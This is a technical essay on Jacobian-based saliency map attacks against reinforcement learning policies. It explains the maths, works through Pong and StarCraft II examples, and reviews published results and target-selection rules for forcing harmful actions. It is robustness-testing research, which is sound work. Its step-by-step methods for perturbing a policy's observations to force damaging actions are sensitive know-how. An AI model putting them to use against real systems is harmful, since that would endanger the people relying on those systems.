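# Saliency-based adversarial attacks on discrete-action reinforcement learning policies

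## Policies, observations and gradients

A saliency attack makes a trained policy take a wrong action by changing a few of the numbers in its input. The attacker computes derivatives that measure how fast each action's score changes as each input number changes. The attacker then picks the numbers whose changes can raise a wrong action's score above the score of the action the policy would otherwise take.

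The policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To test how robust a policy is, engineers run the attack on it themselves. Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack. Behzadan and Munir (2017) point out in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that networks err far more often on deliberately altered inputs than on noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives a similar reason for studying attackers who are assumed to know everything about a system. This assumption is very strong, but it lets testers see how the system performs in the worst case.

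*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) for use against networks that classify images. Attacks on policies followed in 2017. Behzadan and Munir ran JSMA against a network that plays the video game Pong, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games with a gradient method that takes less computation. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted JSMA to attack one member of a team in the strategy game StarCraft II and called the result d-JSMA. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, include a version of JSMA in an open-source library for testing policies.

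### From observation to action

An observation is a list of numbers called features. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task that Mohan and colleagues use, an observation has eight features. The StarCraft agents receive 96, each between −1 and 1. The Atari policies receive four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 features.

A discrete-action policy turns this list into one score for each of a finite set of actions. In a Q-network, an action's score is its Q-value, which is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the policy takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards (with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less). The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. For example, if a Pong policy's Q-values are 2.0 for moving the paddle up, 1.8 for leaving it where it is and 1.0 for moving it down, the paddle moves up. Adding 100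 to all three values would not change the choice, because only the differences between scores affect it.

Other policies are trained to output probabilities. Their network gives each action a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 were logits, softmax would give up 46%, stay 37% and down 17%. Here too, adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 0.2 between the Q-values of up and stay is an estimate that staying put will bring 0.2 less reward, but a gap between logits cannot be read this way because logits are not measured in units of reward.

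Some softmax policies take the most probable action, and others sample an action according to the probabilities. In the example, a policy that samples already chooses an action other than up more than half the time, even with no attacker present. A tester who wants to count changed actions therefore has to compare the most probable action before and after the attack, or compare the whole distributions.

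An attacker needs derivatives, but the derivative of the choice of action is zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change to a feature almost never changes which action scores highest. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their Q-networks by passing the Q-values through a softmax when computing the attack. During play, the policy still took the action with the highest Q-value. Saliency attacks avoid the problem by differentiating the scores instead of the choice.

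For a softmax policy, the gradient can be taken from either the logits or the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues stopped one layer before the probabilities because the last step produced extreme derivative values and made the saliency map less accurate. The softmax formula shows part of the problem. The derivative of an action's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. When a policy is confident, its probabilities therefore barely change even when the logits do.

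### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. At each step, the adversary replaces the observation of the true state s with another from a set B(s) of permitted alterations. The policy chooses its action from the altered observation, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The paper gives the example of a car that plans a route through a wall because its GPS reading is wrong, although the error does not change the car's actual position.

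The attacker alters only the agent's observations, so it can cause damage only through the actions the agent takes. Each new observation comes from the true state, and the attacker has to alter it again, although a policy with memory, such as the recurrent network in each StarCraft agent, can carry traces of earlier alterations forward. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses the same setting, in which the attacker knows the true state at every step and the agent receives only the altered one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this setting from two others that are also studied as robustness. In one, an opponent inside the game changes the true state with its own moves. In the other, the physics differs from training, for instance because a mass or a length has changed. A policy that withstands altered observations may do badly in either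 of these settings, and vice versa.

The attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute derivatives. Most authors call this a white-box attack, but NIST reserves that term for full knowledge, including the training data, and classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as gray-box. The distinction makes no practical difference for a saliency attack, since the derivatives do not depend on the training data once the weights are fixed. Lin and colleagues (2020) assume access to the weights and observations of a single agent in a team of five, reasoning that an intruder in a distributed system might well get into one node and no further.

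An attacker without the policy's weights can train a substitute network and use it to compute the changes to the observations. When Behzadan and Munir tested changes computed for one Pong network on a second network with the same training experience, more than 70% still worked. A tester who owns the policy doesn't need a substitute, because they can compute the changes on the policy itself.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the policy takes any action other than its original choice. A targeted attack succeeds only if the policy takes a particular wrong action, the target action, chosen beforehand by the attacker. With two actions the aims are the same, and with more than two the targeted attack is at least as hard. JSMA in its original form is targeted, but Mohan and colleagues describe every attack in their library, including JSMA, as maximising the policy's loss and mention no target action,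 which suggests an untargeted aim. Two results reported for JSMA may therefore come from attacks with different aims. The literature also uses the word "targeted" loosely. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to an attack that forces a whole policy on the agent rather than one action at one step.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every action score with respect to every feature. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative. Computing it takes the same chain rule that training uses, except that the derivatives are those of the network's outputs rather than of its training error, and they run with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. For the Pong policy with scores 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and with only two features, it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

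| | up | stay | down |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| feature 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Each entry is the rate at which an action's score changes with a feature. If feature 1 rises by a small amount, the score for up rises by twice that amount and the score for down falls by the same amount. When several features change, the predicted change in each action's score is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its entry for that action.

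Decreasing feature 1 by 0.2 changes the scores to 1.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The policy now keeps the paddle still, so an untargeted attack has succeeded. This decrease is not enough for an attacker who wants the paddle to go down, but a decrease of 0.6 gives 0.8, 1.5 and 1.6, and the policy chooses down. Feature 2 is much less useful to the attacker. Raising it by 0.2 gives 2.24, 2.0 and 1.22, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

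A real table is larger. Lin and colleagues (2020) show one as a heat map for a StarCraft agent with five available actions and 96 features, which gives 480 derivatives for a single observation.

The predictions hold only near the observation at which the attacker computed the table, because the network's output does not change at a constant rate. Papernot and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that has learned the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of about 14, whereas the slope is close to zero when the second input is near 0. Saliency attacks therefore change the input a little at a time and recompute the table after each change. The decrease of 0.6 above is only an estimate if made in one step, and the attacker would have to check it by running the network.

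### The cost of a change

An attacker who can change anything by any amount can nearly always succeed, so a result is meaningful only alongside the size of the change. Three measures of size are common in this research. Suppose the attacker adds (0.3, 0, −0.5) to an observation with three features.

- The L0 cost is the number of features changed, here 2.
- The L1 cost is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.8.
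- The L-infinity cost is the largest single change, here 0.5.

Work on images often uses a fourth measure, the ordinary straight-line distance, or L2. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list L0, L2 and L-infinity as the usual three and don't name a best one, because none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. Visual similarity matters little for a list of game or sensor readings that nobody looks at. The important limits there are which readings an attacker could reach and how far the attacker could move each one before a plausibility check caught the change.

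The costs constrain one another only loosely. The L1 cost is at least the L-infinity cost and at most the L-infinity cost times the number of features changed, which in the example puts it between 0.5 and 1.0. This range widens as more features change. Lin and colleagues report an average L1 cost of 8.3 for their strongest attack on the StarCraft agent. A cost of 8.3 could come from shifting all 96 features by about 0.09, or from changing only five features, four of them from one end of their range to the other.

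The measure of a change's size also favours some attacks over others. Papernot and colleagues count the changed features and let each one change as far as its range allows, which suits a method built to change few features. For discrete-action policies, Mohan and colleagues cap the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one feature, at values between 0.01 and 0.05 in their usage example. A cap of 0.05 would rule out the change (0.3, 0, −0.5) and prevent the large changes to a few features that a saliency attack depends on. All of these figures make sense only if the features share a scale, because a change of 0.5 is large for a feature that runs from −1 to 1 and trivial for one that runs into the thousands.

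### Three measures of success

An attack's "success" can mean that it changed the policy's action, made the policy take a target action, or lowered the return (the total reward over an episode). *WMAttack* (2026), a method that searches for effective attacks on agents with a learned model of their world, separately measures the share of decisions at which the top action changed and the drop in return. It divides this drop by the return without an attack, adding 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number near zero when that return is small.

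The share of actions an attack changes does not reliably indicate how much it reduces the return. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (a different group from the StarCraft one), give an example from Pong. At step 84 of a game, a small perturbation switches the action from up to down, and the paddle eventually misses the ball. At step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, a perturbation has no effect on the reward. In a hypothetical rally of 100 decisions, an attacker who changes 40 of them while the ball is travelling away has a changed-action rate of 40% but may not reduce the return, provided that the paddle gets back in time. Another attacker wins the point by changing one decision at the right moment, a rate of 1%.

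Causing the agent to take the target action doesn't guarantee a loss of reward either, because the target may be harmless. In the StarCraft experiments, one attack caused the target action slightly less often than another but reduced the team's reward more, because its targets were better chosen. Lin and colleagues (2017) conclude that lost reward is the proper measure for an attack on a reinforcement learning agent. I agree when the question is how much harm an attacker can do. Lost reward is less helpful for finding out why an attack failed, since the return can be unchanged either because the perturbation never altered an action or because it altered forty that did not matter.

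If no permitted alteration changes the policy's action probabilities, the return cannot fall. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary can reduce the policy's expected discounted reward by at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities it can cause. The constant is very large, however. If a reward one step later counts for 99% of a reward now, a common setting, the constant is 19,802 times the largest possible reward per step, while the worst conceivable loss is only 200 times that reward. The bound therefore rules out some losses only when the largest shift is below about 1%. For a policy that always takes its top action, changing the action in even one state is a shift of 100%, so the bound rules out no loss.

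## How the original attack scores features

JSMA works in rounds. In each round the attacker uses the Jacobian to give every feature a score, changes the feature with the highest score and checks what the network now decides. Papernot and colleagues aim at a target class of image, which for a policy becomes a target action. Before starting, the attacker fixes the target class, the step size theta (the amount by which a selected feature changes in one round) and a budget, which in the original is the largest number of features the attack may change. The attack then runs as follows:

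1. Run the network on the current input. Stop if it chooses the target class, if the budget has run out or if no changeable features remain.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
3. Turn the Jacobian into a saliency map, which is a list with one score per feature.
4. Change the highest-scoring feature by theta. If this takes the feature to the end of its permitted range, remove it from the candidates.
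5. Go back to step 1.

The attack never undoes a change. Papernot and colleagues call it a best-first search without backtracking. This keeps the attack fast, but a poor early choice stays in the input to the end. A failed attack therefore shows only that one sequence of changes did not work.

The 2015 version covers feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. The simplest way to adapt it to a recurrent policy is to hold the policy's memory fixed and differentiate with respect to the current observation alone. This ignores any effect the altered observation has on later decisions through the memory.

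### The two maps

The score of a feature depends on two numbers from the Jacobian. Call the derivative of the target's score with respect to that feature α, and the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores β. The map for increasing features is:

- score = α × |β| if α is positive and β is negative
- score = 0 otherwise

The condition on α excludes features whose increase would lower the target's score. The condition on β excludes features whose increase would raise the other scores, taken together. The map for decreasing features reverses both signs, because lowering a feature with a negative α raises the target:

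- score = |α| × β if α is negative and β is positive
- score = 0 otherwise

In the original attack, the attacker picks one of these maps and uses it for the whole run.

For example, the invented Pong policy from the previous section gives scores of 2.0 for up, 1.8 for stay and 1.0 for down, and the derivatives of those scores for feature 1 are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. If the target is down, α is −1.0 and β is 2.5, so feature 1 scores 2.5 on the decreasing map. Feature 2 has derivatives of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, so α is 1.1, β is 2.2, and the feature scores zero on both maps. The attacker therefore lowers feature 1. If theta is 0.2 and the derivatives don't change, the policy switches to stay after the first round. Stay is not the target, so the attack continues, and the policy switches to down after the third round.

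If the target is stay, the attack fails on the same policy. Feature 1 now has an α of 0.5 and a β of 1.0, and feature 2 has an α of 1.0 and a β of 2.3. Both features score zero on both maps, so the attack has no feature to change. Yet lowering feature 1 by 0.2 would make the policy choose stay, because it lowers the score for stay by 0.1 and the score for up by 0.4. The policy only compares scores, so it can choose the target even when the target's score falls, but the condition on α excludes such changes.

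Because the score multiplies α by |β|, a feature that strongly raises the target or strongly lowers the other classes, but not both, can score close to zero. For example, an α of 10 and a β of −0.01 give a score of 0.1. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless describe a high score as the mark of a feature that does either or both. The product also favours features whose two effects are of similar size. If there are only two actions, a feature with an α of 4 and a β of −1 closes the gap between them at a rate of 5 and scores 4. A feature with an α of 2.2 and a β of −2.2 closes it at a rate of 4.4 but scores 4.84, so JSMA chooses the slower one.

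### Logits, probabilities and the need for two conditions

The map needs two conditions because Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives from the layer before softmax. If they had used the softmax probabilities, which sum to 1, any increase in the target's probability would be matched by an equal total decrease in the other classes, so β would always equal −α. A feature that met one condition would also meet the other, and its score would be α squared. The increasing map would then just rank features by how fast they raise the target's probability. Logits have no fixed sum, so one feature can raise all of them at once, and the attacker has to check the target and the other classes separately. The same applies to a Q-network, because Q-values have no fixed sum either.

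Even a feature that meets both conditions may not raise the target's probability, p. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, derive the rate at which the logarithm of p changes with a feature. The rate is (1 − p) × α minus the sum of the other classes' logit derivatives, each multiplied by that class's probability. This sum gives likely classes much more weight than unlikely ones, whereas β counts them all equally.

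For example, suppose the target has a probability of 0.1, the leading class 0.8 and a third class 0.1, and a feature's logit derivatives for the three are 1, 2 and −4. Here α is 1 and β is −2, so the feature passes and scores 2. But the formula gives 0.9 − (1.6 − 0.4) = −0.3, so increasing the feature makes the target less likely. The leading class gains on the target, but β is still negative because the third class falls by more than the leading class rises. The same would happen with three Q-values that had these derivatives. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, say the second condition ignores features positively correlated with classes other than the target. That is stricter than the condition itself, which lets a feature raise any single rival as long as the others fall by more in total.

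Papernot and colleagues report better results from logits than from probabilities but give no figures for the comparison. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested both versions on three image collections and found that the logit version needed more changes. When the attack increased pixel values in images of handwritten digits, it changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. The gap was similar for pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. These are best-case figures because they count, for each image, only the target class that the attack reached in the fewest rounds.

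The result reversed on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that pushes the derivatives of the probabilities towards zero. On the digits, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time with probabilities and 100% of the time with logits. Logits are therefore the safer choice against a very confident softmax policy, although the attack changes more features when it uses them. A Q-network's final outputs are its Q-values, so a tester attacking one faces this choice only if they add a softmax.

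### Why the attack already searched pairs

Very few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs in their experiments. They add up the two pixels' values of α and of β, apply the conditions to the sums, and change both pixels of the best pair by theta. Their example has one pixel that just fails the condition on β and another that just fails the condition on α:

| | α (target) | β (all others) | score for increasing |
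|---|---|---|---|
| first pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Each pixel offsets the other's small flaw, so the pair gets a high score. The example also shows how strict the single-pixel test is. Suppose there are ten classes, as with digits, so that β is a sum over nine rivals. Raising only the first pixel then increases the target relative to the average rival at a rate of 5 − 0.1/9, or about 4.99. Raising both increases it at about 5.16. The first pixel therefore accounts for 97% of the gain, yet it fails the test because its total effect on the nine other classes is 0.1 instead of zero or less. Adding the second pixel produces a pair that passes, but doubles the number of features changed. A different pair might gain more from its second pixel, and the average rival is not always the one that matters, but a low pass rate for single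 features does not mean that they are useless.

Wiyatno and Xu also say that the attack uses pairs because the test is strict, and that the condition on β, the sum over the other classes, is usually the one that fails. But they define the maps with probabilities, so the condition on β cannot fail unless the condition on α does. Their explanation does hold for logits and Q-values. Lin and colleagues had this problem with the StarCraft agent, where a single feature often moved all the Q-values in the same direction by similar amounts.

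Searching pairs takes much more computation than searching single features. A 784-pixel digit image has 306,936 possible pairs, and the attacker scores every pair still available in each round. Papernot and colleagues considered larger groups but noted that the number of combinations, and so the computation, grows with the size of the group.

An attack can change two features per round without searching over pairs. The library by Mohan and colleagues, for example, changes the top two features of a saliency ranking in each round by default. If such a ranking scores features one at a time with the 2015 map, both pixels in the example score zero and the attack never finds the pair. Anyone comparing two results for "JSMA" should therefore check whether each implementation scored pairs jointly.

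### The 2015 results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network. The network classified 99.41% of the test images correctly. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Theta was +1, so the attack set each selected pixel to its maximum and removed it from the list of candidates. They used this large step because they wanted to change few pixels, and smaller steps had led the attack to change more.

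The original evaluation used 10,000 images from each of three subsets of the collection. The attack tried to turn each image into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. It could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 rounds of two pixels each. It reached its target in 97.10% of the attempts, and each attempt took less than a second. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. The success rate was 97.05% for both the images the network had been trained on and the test images.

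Decreasing pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7% in 9,000 attempts using the decreasing map. The successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels on average, 3.62%, but this does not show that decreasing requires fewer changes, because the average leaves out the hard cases that failed, and more of them failed here. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. It may also matter that the attacker has fewer pixels to work with, since most of a digit image is black background and a pixel already at zero cannot go lower. Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on 99.1% of digits by decreasing pixels with logit derivatives, though they set no limit on the number of rounds and counted only the easiest target for each image. The 64.7% is therefore weak evidence about decreases in general, and weaker still about observations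 in which a typical feature sits mid-range and can move both ways.

Success also depended on the digits involved. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and 1 and 7 were hard to reach as targets. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that the difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the original class, but then needed a similar number to reach the target as other pairs did. They link this to the network's confidence, which was higher for some digits than for others. They also proposed predicting difficulty from the share of features that score zero in the first round, a measure they call adversarial distance.

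These figures from the original attack do not predict how well it will work against a policy. The network had 784 inputs, and the attacker could change each one across its whole range. A policy with eight or 96 inputs gives the attacker far fewer combinations to try, and a tester may allow only small changes to each input.

### The first use on a Q-network

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir attacked a Q-network that played a Python version of Pong against an opponent that followed simple rules. The network received four consecutive greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 features, and chose whether to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still. After about 16 hours of training, it won 51% of its games.

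Behzadan and Munir saved copies of the network at regular intervals during training. For each copy, they drew 100 observations at random from the network's stored experience and used JSMA to try to make the network choose a randomly selected action other than its current best. JSMA succeeded every time on every copy. They ran the same test with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training.

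This result was the first to show that an attacker can control a Q-network's choice of action through a saliency map. It does not show that JSMA is more efficient than FGSM, because Behzadan and Munir do not report how many pixels JSMA changed, so the comparison does not hold the size of the change equal. They also do not specify whether they scored single pixels or pairs, although scoring every pair of the 25,600 features would mean about 328 million scores per round. The attack succeeded in all 100 attempts, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The test counted only changed actions and did not measure lost reward.

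Another experiment measured the effect on the score during training. Behzadan and Munir first trained an adversarial network to lose at Pong by rewarding it with the negative of the normal score. They then trained a new Q-network on the game while an attacker altered its observations. The adversarial network supplied the target action at each step, and the attacker computed the JSMA changes on a substitute network that learned from the same observations. The attacked network soon earned less reward than an undisturbed one and kept losing throughout the experiment. Because the altered observations also affected what the network learned, the losses do not show how much JSMA would lower the score of a fully trained policy.

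## Choosing the action to force

JSMA needs a target output. For an image classifier, almost any target will do, because every wrong label is an error. For a policy, the harm an action does depends on the state. In StarCraft, walking away from the enemy wastes firepower at the start of a fight but may save a badly damaged unit later. An attacker who wants to lower the return therefore has to choose a target at each step, based on how much harm each action would do in that state.

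In their StarCraft study, Lin and colleagues split the attack into two steps. At each timestep, a separate adversarial policy takes the victim's observation as input and outputs the action estimated to harm the team most. The attacker then perturbs the observation, using a saliency map over pairs of features, until the victim's network ranks that action highest.

The attack needs two steps because the attacker can differentiate the victim's Q-values with respect to the observation, but not the team's reward. The reward also depends on the game, and estimating it involves operations such as taking a maximum, which Lin and colleagues treat as non-differentiable. The first step therefore uses reinforcement learning, which tries actions and records the reward, so it needs no derivatives of the game. It requires only queries to the team's policy and the environment. The second step differentiates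 the Q-values, so it requires the victim's weights.

### The StarCraft team

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, built the test bed from small battles in StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each of the team's units. On the map 2s3z, two Stalkers (which shoot from a distance) and three Zealots (which fight at close range) face an identical army run by the game's scripted AI. The team loses if time runs out. It earns reward for the damage it deals, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for a win, all scaled so that the maximum is about 20. The team keeps the reward for damage even when it loses, so a defeat can still earn a good part of the 20. The map is easy, since a fixed rule that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy wins 90% of games.

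Each unit has 11 actions: four moves, stop, an attack on each of the five enemies, and a "no-op" that only dead units can take. A unit can see as far as 9 but can attack only enemies within a distance of 6. When no enemy is in attack range, a living unit has only the four moves and stop, which may be why the heat map of derivatives described earlier has five actions.

The figure of 96 features can be reconstructed from other papers. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists 80 observation numbers for this map, such as the distance, health and shield of each visible unit. The standard agent network also receives the agent's last action (11 numbers) and a code for which of the five agents it is (5 numbers), which makes 96. If this reconstruction is right, 16 of the features are not sensor readings,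 so an intruder who controlled only the sensors could not change them.

The team learned to play with QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), a training method for agents that train together but act separately. Each agent has its own Q-network. During training, a mixing network combines the Q-values of the agents' chosen actions into one estimate of the team's future reward. The full state of the game determines the mixing network's weights, which are never negative, so a rise in one agent's Q-value cannot lower the team value. During play, each agent takes the action with its own highest Q-value, without using the mixing network.

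Rashid and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, only the team value estimates a return, not an agent's own Q-value. A gap of 1 between two of the victim's Q-values therefore doesn't mean that the team would lose 1 unit of reward.

The victim is one of the two Stalkers. Its four teammates keep their trained policies throughout.

### Five ways to pick a target

Lin and colleagues compare five rules:

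- Random: pick an available action at random.
- Local worst (LW): pick the available action with the lowest Q-value in the victim's network.
- QMIX worst: pass each available action's Q-value through the mixing network and pick the action that gives the lowest team value.
- Optimized worst (OW): pick the action chosen by a policy trained to minimise the team's reward.
- Optimized worst with regularization (OWR): do the same, but penalise targets whose Q-value is far from that of the victim's original action.

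Local worst and QMIX worst should nearly always pick the same action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, explains that team values rank an agent's actions in the same order as the agent's own Q-values when the other agents' actions are fixed. The victim's lowest-valued action therefore also gives the lowest team value, apart from ties, so a tester loses almost nothing by leaving out QMIX worst. QMIX worst also needs the full game state to set the mixing weights, which an intruder at a single agent would not have.

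The action with the lowest Q-value is the most harmful single mistake, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent plays well afterwards. That action may not be the most harmful one when the attacker strikes at every step, since more forced actions will follow. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this for continuous actions by training a separate Q-function for the policy under attack. The target for training this Q-function is calculated as if the attacker will again make the most harmful permitted change at the next step.

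The values of bad actions may also be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues observe that QMIX trains its estimate of the team's reward on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so the estimate is poor when one agent doesn't. Lee and colleagues saw an effect of this on two larger maps, where attacks that forced the lowest-valued action often made units move back and forth.

OW learns the cost of forced actions from experience. Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary learning problem for one agent with the goal reversed. The attacker chooses the weights θ′ of the adversarial policy to

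minimise Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, sₜ is the state, aₜ is the victim's action and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Lin and colleagues train a Q-network for this. Once trained, it needs only the victim's observation, so an intruder at one agent could run it. Training it is more demanding, because the attacker has to dictate the victim's actions over many games and see the team's reward, which in practice calls for a simulator.

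### Keeping the target within reach

OW ignores whether the attacker can actually make the victim take the target action. Lin and colleagues found that the search for a perturbation sometimes failed when the target's Q-value was too far from the original action's. OWR therefore adds a penalty to the loss that trains the adversarial network:

L = Σ [(y − Q(o, a))² + λd²], with y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

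The first term is the usual Q-learning error, where o is the victim's observation, a the forced action, r the reward, and o′ and a′ the next observation and action. In the second term, d is the gap in Q-value between the target and the original best action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Before any perturbation, the margin equals minus this gap, and the perturbation must more than close the gap for the attack to succeed. Targets with a small gap therefore tend to need smaller changes.

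The gap is a rough measure of difficulty. In the Pong example from the first section, the policy prefers up, with stay 0.2 behind and down 1.0 behind, so the squared penalty is 25 times as large for down as for stay. But if the derivatives remain constant, the attacker has to lower feature 1 by just over 0.13 to obtain stay and by just over 0.53 to obtain down, only four times as much. Stay is already in the lead by the time down overtakes up, so down must overtake stay too, and the penalty doesn't account for this.

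Anyone reimplementing OWR has to settle two details that the published formula leaves open. The first is the sign of r. Lin and colleagues call r the reward, but it has to be the negative of the team's reward, because y contains a maximum over future actions and training therefore favours actions that increase r. The second is which network supplies the Q-values in d. The paper's argument about difficulty suggests the victim's network, but its weights are fixed, so the penalty as written would have zero derivative with respect to the weights being trained and no effect on training. If the Q-values come from the adversarial network, the penalty does affect training, but it no longer measures how hard it is to change the victim's action.

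One way to get the intended trade-off is to put the penalty in the attacker's reward, r = −R − λd², with d taken from the victim's network. This is a suggestion based on the formula, and Lin and colleagues do not report doing it. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the attacker can force one of two actions. The first lowers the team's reward by 0.6 and has a gap d of 3, so it is worth 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 to the attacker. The second lowers the team's reward by 0.4 and has a gap of 1, so it is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the attacker prefers it. If the first action lowered the team's reward by 2.0 instead, it would be worth 1.55, and the attacker would choose it despite its larger gap.

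The original action has a gap of zero, so the attacker does not perturb the victim when no other action does enough harm to justify its penalty. This fits OWR's aim of concentrating on the steps that matter most to the team's reward. A tester who reports how often the victim took the target action should count the unperturbed steps separately, since the victim takes the target action on those steps without being attacked.

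### Results when the attacker controls the victim directly

To test the choice of target on its own, Lin and colleagues let each rule dictate the victim's actions and left the observations unperturbed. They ran 500 games per method:

| Rule | Games won | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.80% | 20.00 |
| Random | 3.40% | 11.10 |
| QMIX worst | 1.41% | 10.58 |
| Local worst | 1.00% | 10.52 |
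| OW | 0% | 9.39 |
| OWR | 0% | 9.35 |

Random actions by one unit already cut the win rate to 3.4%, which leaves little room for the other rules to differ on this measure. Local worst allowed five wins in 500 games, and OW allowed none. If the two rules were equally harmful, all five wins would still occur under the same rule about one time in 16.

Reward separates the rules better. OWR lowers the team's reward by 10.65, and random actions lower it by 8.90, or 84% as much. Learning which actions to force therefore lowers reward by 1.75 more than random choice and 1.17 more than local worst. The published averages have no measure of spread, so small differences mean little. The 0.06 difference between local worst and QMIX worst is probably noise, because the two rules should choose the same actions. The 0.04 difference between OW and OWR can't show that the penalty finds more harmful actions,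 because a perfectly trained OW would minimise reward at least as well as any other policy with the same information. The penalty is meant to help when the attacker has to induce actions through perturbations, and OWR did slightly better than OW in that setting.

In replays, the victim under local worst or QMIX worst walks out of the enemy's sight and stays hidden even after its teammates are dead. Under OW and OWR it also hides at first, but when the team is nearly beaten it approaches the enemy, usually backs away once it is within sight, and dies. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates along, which could explain part of the lower reward, since a teammate drawn out of the fight deals less damage. The victim's own death does not explain the lower reward, because the reward rule deducts nothing for a lost unit.

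The paper gives the team's win rate without an attack as 98.9% in the abstract and introduction but 99.80% in the table. The table's figure corresponds to 499 wins in 500 games. Since no whole number of wins in 500 games gives 98.9%, that figure presumably comes from a different set of games. Both are close to the 99% that Samvelyan and colleagues report for QMIX on this map, and the comparison holds with either.

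### What carries over to a single agent

The near-total loss of wins under random actions comes from how this team was trained as well as from its size, so a tester should not expect random actions to do the same damage to every team. When Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit, ordinary QMIX teams won no games on 2s3z but still won 80.8% on a map with nine units a side. Four units can win on 2s3z, because teams that they had trained to cope with broken cooperation won 81.7% of games there with one unit disabled.

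The two-step method can also be used against a single agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes PA-ATLA, in which an adversary learns the worst action for the agent and a targeted version of FGSM then forces it. QMIX worst has no single-agent equivalent because there is no mixing network. Local worst applies directly, and the Q-values of an ordinary Q-network do estimate return.

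OW becomes simpler without teammates, because an attacker who controls every action just learns the worst way to play the game, which does not depend on the victim's policy. Behzadan and Munir trained a network of this kind to lose at Pong. A tester comparing several policies in one environment could train one such adversary and use it against all of them. The OWR penalty, however, would have to be calculated for each policy, because it depends on the victim's Q-values.

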